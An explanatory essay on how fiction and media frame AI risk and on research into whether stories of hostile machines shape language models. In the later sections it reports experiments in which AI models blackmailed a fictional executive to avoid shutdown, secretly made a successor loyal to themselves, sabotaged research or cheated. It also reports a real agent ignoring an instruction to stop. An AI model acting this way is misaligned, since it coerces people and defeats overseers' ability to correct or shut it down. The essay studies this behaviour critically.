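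City AM's piece also uses stories selectively. It claims that in all known myths and religions, created beings are more or less well disposed to their creators, but Victor Frankenstein's creature and Satan both turn against theirs. Wiener discussed *Paradise Lost* because it depicts a contest between God and a being God had made. Even if the claim about myths were true, it would show only how people imagine creation.

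The article's better objection is that AI showed no sign of general intelligence. This is the right kind of objection, and it addresses the first step of the argument. But the article dates from late 2017 or later, before chatbots could write essays and programs on request, and progress since then has made the objection outdated.

Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films as if they were scientific claims, and sometimes attribute those plots to researchers who have disowned them. He points out that the machines in *The Matrix* would gain little by farming people for power, since a human body produces about as much electricity as a potato and costs much more to farm. However, people who worry about losing control of AI don't expect machines to use them as batteries, so refuting the film doesn't answer their concerns. President Trump's description of warnings about losing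 control of AI as a "hoax" is harsher because it accuses the people who give them of deceit, but it doesn't address the steps of their argument either.

### Who mentions the Terminator?

The opposite complaint is that films make a real danger look silly or lead people to watch for the wrong one. AI experts disagree about which mistake is worse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey whose title uses slang for a person's estimate of the chance of disaster, asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. Another named the idea that the risk comes from "rogue AI", because they thought slow damage to society would do more harm. A third was more worried about "evil corporations" than "evil AI". These comments were selected, so they show a range of views but not how common each one is.

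The campaign against autonomous weapons provides the best evidence that ridicule can hold back a serious cause. Charli Carpenter described the campaign's history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. Reporters were illustrating stories about military robots with the Terminator as early as 2007. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, asked humanitarian organisations for help, the organisations refused because they feared that people would regard the issue as science fiction and accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not begin until April 2013.

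Once the campaign existed, its opponents accused it of hype. In May 2014 delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. According to Carpenter, no campaigner there mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator. The speakers who brought up science fiction favoured the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" where others demonised. Newspapers also used science fiction, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a picture from *RoboCop*. Carpenter's blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging* likewise attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers.

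The campaigners chose the name "killer robots" knowing all this. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that they had learned from a character in *Game of Thrones* that "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". The name attracted attention, which the campaign then tried to use for other purposes. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, it said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and it used terms such as "meaningful human control" in its papers for governments.

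Carpenter's account is sympathetic to the campaign and relies heavily on its members, who had reason to present themselves as the sober side. A later Good Authority article acknowledges that activists do use images from popular culture to reinforce their arguments. The article discusses her survey experiment with Kevin Young, which found that the label made no significant difference to opinion. Her Geneva observations are harder to discount, because she was there and the speeches were made in front of 87 delegations. They suggest that a film reference is often more useful to someone dismissing a danger than to someone warning of one.

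Films also have plenty of killer robots that audiences like. In a 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter named Data, who carries a weapon like any other *Star Trek* officer; R2-D2, who has fought in several wars; and the reformed Terminator of the second film. She asked why journalists keep choosing stories of robot uprisings instead, and suspected that people were already uneasy about leaving killing to machines. A reader objected that the good robots are mostly good because they fight bad ones, which is fair but doesn't explain why journalists prefer the uprising.

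Military AI is the clearest example for the complaint that films draw attention to the wrong danger. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasts stories of people fighting intelligent machines with "mundane" military uses of AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions. The software company Palantir, for example, had said that its products were informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. An officer who approves a list of targets compiled by software may have little idea how it chose them. This is a problem of control in Wiener's sense, even though a person is formally in charge, and someone watching for an armed robot would miss it.

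### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

People who study bias, surveillance and working conditions often make a more serious charge, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this charge into claims that can be checked separately. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. The paper gives more weight to another claim, that technology executives could divert attention by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. That is a complaint about lobbying, though, and it applies whichever risk the executives discuss.

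In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more throughout.

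This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. The experiments are large, and they compare groups that differ only in what they read. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and the people who make the charge are often thinking of governments and research funders. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings a year and holds one on extinction, it has one fewer for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms.

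The media scholars Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach (2025) distinguish strong AI narratives, which are about future machines that match or surpass people, from weak ones, which are attempts to make sense of existing systems and their effects. They want weak narratives at the centre of public debate, where strong ones tend to take over. On this account, the danger of strong narratives is less that readers stop caring about biased software than that nobody tells them about it.

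The distinction between strong and weak narratives fits films well, but it fits the argument about losing control less well. Bostrom's paperclip machine belongs to a strong narrative because it does not exist. A report that an AI agent in use today ignored an instruction to stop is a weak narrative because it concerns a real product, but it is also about loss of control. Someone who put weak narratives first would therefore still have to discuss loss of control, and could do so with evidence.

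Experts do not seem to divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so no single danger dominates, and the leading ones include both present harms and possible catastrophes.

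Some people who want stricter rules for AI object that extinction warnings don't move anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine rapid growth and cannot see themselves in the story. They find that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Their work comes from organisations that specialise in campaigning and policy, and they were looking for effective messages, not assessing whether the warnings are true. Their finding is compatible with that of Hoes and Gilardi, whose readers became more worried about catastrophe but still cared more about harms closer to home.

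Researchers who find that warnings about extinction by AI do no harm may still call the danger science fiction. When Hoes announced such a finding, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many people take the risk of extinction seriously, called the phrase totally inappropriate but accepted the finding. The post also took the phrase as a sign that any bias Hoes had would have worked against the finding. That inference is reasonable, because a researcher who regards extinction by AI as fiction has little reason to want evidence that warnings about it are harmless.

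## Language models trained on stories of hostile machines

Developers train language models to predict text, including plays, film plots and many arguments about whether AI will destroy humanity. Stories about hostile machines could therefore influence how a language model behaves, whereas a play about a robot revolt cannot make a welding robot revolt, because the robot does not learn from text.

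Writing as TurnTrout (2025), the Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that such text could make models dangerous. In his account, a model learns from human writing how an AI tends to behave, its developers tell it that it is an AI, and it then behaves as the writers feared. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, and some people call it "hyperstition".

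### How a model could learn a part

*Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*, by the AI Futures Project, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. It can then continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled character. Then, in post-training, developers reward the answers they like, such as helpful and honest ones. They also give the model problems with checkable solutions, for instance in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever solves them.

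To predict how a story continues, a model has to learn how different characters behave. If someone types "You are an AI assistant", a model fresh from pretraining will tend to continue as the AIs in its training text would. Later training should replace that behaviour with what the developers want. Turner worries mostly about situations that later training did not cover, where the model may go back to behaving like the AIs in its pretraining text.

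Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless demonstration in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own experiments, probably because the published transcripts were in its training text. Anthropic had to train the behaviour out. This is good evidence that text about a misbehaving AI can affect a real product, though the text in this case came from research rather than fiction.

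Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely resembles what people had predicted online. This may be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only what they are looking for, or because the predictions helped cause the behaviour.

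### Models trained on different text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The baseline model received ordinary web text. For a second version, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL. These documents made up about 9 per cent of the text. A third version received the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems chose harmful actions. A fourth received the same amount of text about AI systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

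The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The harmful action always had a practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources, but not the 1,503 based on textbooks, so the textbook scenarios tested whether what the models learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

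The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. For the last column, the models had gone through later training and received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
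| Harmful examples added only near the end | 67–74% | 60–68% | 42–43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the most useful effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do damage is weaker. Adding them throughout training raised the rate on the article questions by only six points, despite nearly 2,800 documents for each of those scenarios, and made no difference on the textbook questions.

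After later training, the model given harmful examples throughout pretraining did better than the baseline, at 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which learns early to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Harmful examples added near the end of pretraining had a lasting effect. But stories about hostile machines are scattered through ordinary training text, so the model given harmful examples throughout is probably the better guide to their influence.

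Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, but the list of terms also removed general discussion of AI, so the drop could be due as much to losing news reports or safety research as to losing stories like HAL's. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent, as would one that chose at random. The baseline favoured one position more than the other models did, which would push its score towards 50 and may also have widened the gap.

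Tice and colleagues tested fiction directly by rewriting more than 5,000 old stories to include a kindly AI. They gave Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories improved the models' choices far less than the documents written for the scenarios did. Much of a story is scenery and plot, which may teach a small model little about shutdown. Hostile machines in fiction may also have little effect, though the researchers did not test that.

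Each version cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained each one only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were also too small to carry out long tasks, so the test shows which answers they picked, not what they would do if given access to an email account.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported tests in which larger AI models worked for invented companies and had access to fictional email accounts. In the best-known test, retold in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI that monitors a company's email learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1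 did so in 80 per cent.

Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, and it had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. When ethical means were available, the models preferred them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the aim was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". So Anthropic wanted a dramatic scene, and the drama may partly explain what the models did.

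On 8 May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted by itself, using software tools. In their account, it therefore relied on its pretraining, treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI behaviour from science fiction.

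In a related test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name chosen at random. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that a model behaves worse when it steps outside the character that later training gave it.

They also tried to change the model's expectations by training it on AI-written stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories concerned ordinary difficult conversations, and none was about blackmail. The AI in them explained its reasons, stayed calm and set healthy boundaries. Training on the stories and on documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in experimental models. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training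 on documents about the constitution lasted through further training by reward.

Unlike the rewritten Huckleberry Finn, these stories seem to have worked well. Anthropic's models are much more capable than those of Tice and colleagues, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did. Explanations mattered in other experiments too. When Anthropic trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in its tests, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also discussed the AI's values cut it to 3 per cent. But Kutasov and colleagues do not know what makes a story work, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

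### Why the cure does not identify the cause

Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs could stop it from blackmailing people wherever the habit came from, just as lessons in good manners can stop a boy swearing whether he learned the words from films, his father or school.

Anthropic's most efficient remedy illustrates why a successful cure doesn't necessarily reveal the cause. It was a small set of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These contained no hostile machines and no AI in danger of shutdown, yet they matched the best result from the much larger set of imitation tests. Their success doesn't show that Claude blackmailed Kyle because it had read too little advice of this kind.

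A critic on the forum LessWrong made a similar objection in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* and offered two other explanations that fit the same data in the comments. In one, the model drew on the many stories in which people blackmail each other and acted like a disgruntled employee. In the other, training by reward gave it a slight tendency to seek power, and it identified blackmail as a way to succeed. The critic argued that, in either case, training on many good stories could have overwhelmed the tendency. Another participant, more sympathetic to Anthropic, thought the contrived plot was probably a big factor too, since the affair has no purpose in the scenario unless someone uses it.

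Later experiments make the first of these explanations more plausible. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a character who has been giving helpful advice is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as cooking and home safety. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9 per cent for a model trained only on harmless stories.

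The model was also more likely to pick up a habit from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the polite ones resembled the assistant its developers had trained it to be. This suggests that HAL, who is courteous, would be a worse influence than the Terminator, and that a charming but corrupt secretary might be as bad as either. However, the model was trained on these stories after all its other training, when new examples have a strong effect, so the results do not show how much the same stories would matter in pretraining.

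The name test also fits several explanations. A model that leaves its trained character when someone calls it by another name might turn into a science-fiction villain, a human schemer or a less careful assistant. Kutasov and colleagues' examples of the blackmailing models' reasoning don't settle the matter either. In one example, the model's reasoning is that its main goal is to serve American interests, that it cannot do so once it is shut down, and that it must therefore act. The model could have learned this from stories about HAL, or worked out that staying switched on helps with nearly any job.

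Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that the experiments with stories show that expectations about AI influence a model's behaviour and can outlast some later training, so science fiction could plausibly have caused the blackmail. To find out whether it did, a researcher could train two large models in the same way, except for leaving hostile machines out of one model's text, and put both through the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they removed nearly all discussion of AI, and their models could not have taken the test.

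Role play may not explain every kind of bad behaviour. Models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes become harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is that the model has taken on the role of a villain. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared models trained this way with models that were only told to be evil. The trained models were less evil the further a question was from their training examples, with an average correlation of −0.75. For the models told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero (−0.08), though it varied widely between models.

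### From "most likely" to "traced"

The technical post by Kutasov and colleagues qualified its claim about science fiction with "most likely". Anthropic's shorter version for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, attributed the blackmail to pretraining and to later training that had failed to correct it, without naming science fiction. On X, the company wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That statement covers more than science fiction, including news and research, but sounds more certain than the technical post.

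The Next Web reported that Anthropic "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction. It added Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, neither of which appears in Anthropic's post. The article later says the explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the cautious "most likely" in its second paragraph, but its headline is much less cautious. According to the LessWrong critic, many people with large followings then presented the finding as proof that writing about dangerous AI is what makes AI dangerous.

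Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of that test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic also warns that its checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

### How long the effect lasts

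The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that pretraining has only a minor influence on how a finished model behaves. Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, and its interest in animal rights resembles Anthropic's outlook more than that of the average robot in fiction. The group also cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents describing it as a frequent cheat. Claude then cheated more on a difficult task, but nearly every kind of later training that addressed its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

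This argument is strongest for situations that later training covers. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail happened because of a gap in that training, so a model can behave well in conversation and still follow patterns from its earlier training in other situations.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly training documents can fix a model's motives. It used models of up to 110 billion parameters, about 16 times as large as those of Tice and colleagues. The models' task was to choose crews for imaginary trading ships. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

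When the motives conflicted, the models mostly followed the documents. The model with the charter followed its rules 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. When asked about the charter in conversation, this model still endorsed it about as readily as before, so its answers would not have revealed the change in its choices.

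Training by reward also weakened the documents' influence, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the benefits survive. The results may differ because the researchers rewarded different things. Anthropic used exercises meant to make the model less harmful, which reinforced its documents. Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that suited either motive, so this training didn't reinforce the charter.

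If a few examples can overturn what a model learned from 190 million tokens of documents, later training can probably overturn much of what it learned from science fiction. Later training could just as easily undo the effect of good stories if developers accidentally reward the wrong behavior. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not yet justify confidence in documents as a solution for powerful AI. However, their experiment with imaginary ships is very different from training a model on decades of stories about machines like itself, and they did not try to reproduce the blackmail result.

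Some researchers expect the stories to matter more as AI improves. Today's models learn that they are AI assistants, and many of the assistants in print are harmless. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses similar methods to teach models compassion for animals, cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that a future model might recognise itself as a superhuman AI, which people have written about much more darkly.

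### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that it should not publish scenarios about AI takeover, in case training AIs on them helped make them come true. The group replied that one more story would make little difference, and that AI companies can leave such text out of their training data if the effect proves serious. It also thought that relying on everyone to keep quiet about AI takeover would be a terrible way to make AI safe, like getting into a self-driving car that chooses its destination from everything people have ever written, then begging people never to mention Death Valley.

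The LessWrong critic added that the theory is convenient for an AI company because it moves the blame to novelists and to people who warn about AI. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had named science fiction about rebellious AIs as a possible cause of AI rebellion and called "doomerism" self-fulfilling. One commenter replied that these were a few passing mentions in a 22,000-word essay. The critic is surely right about responsibility, since Mary Shelley could not have known that anyone would train a machine on *Frankenstein*, while a company chooses its training text and can test its effects.

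Companies could filter stories about hostile machines out of the training data, or label them so that a model learns to treat them as bad examples. Filtering may be less necessary if the model also sees good examples. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models given good examples chose the harmful action about 9 per cent of the time after later training when the ordinary text about AI was left in the data, and 7 per cent when it was removed.
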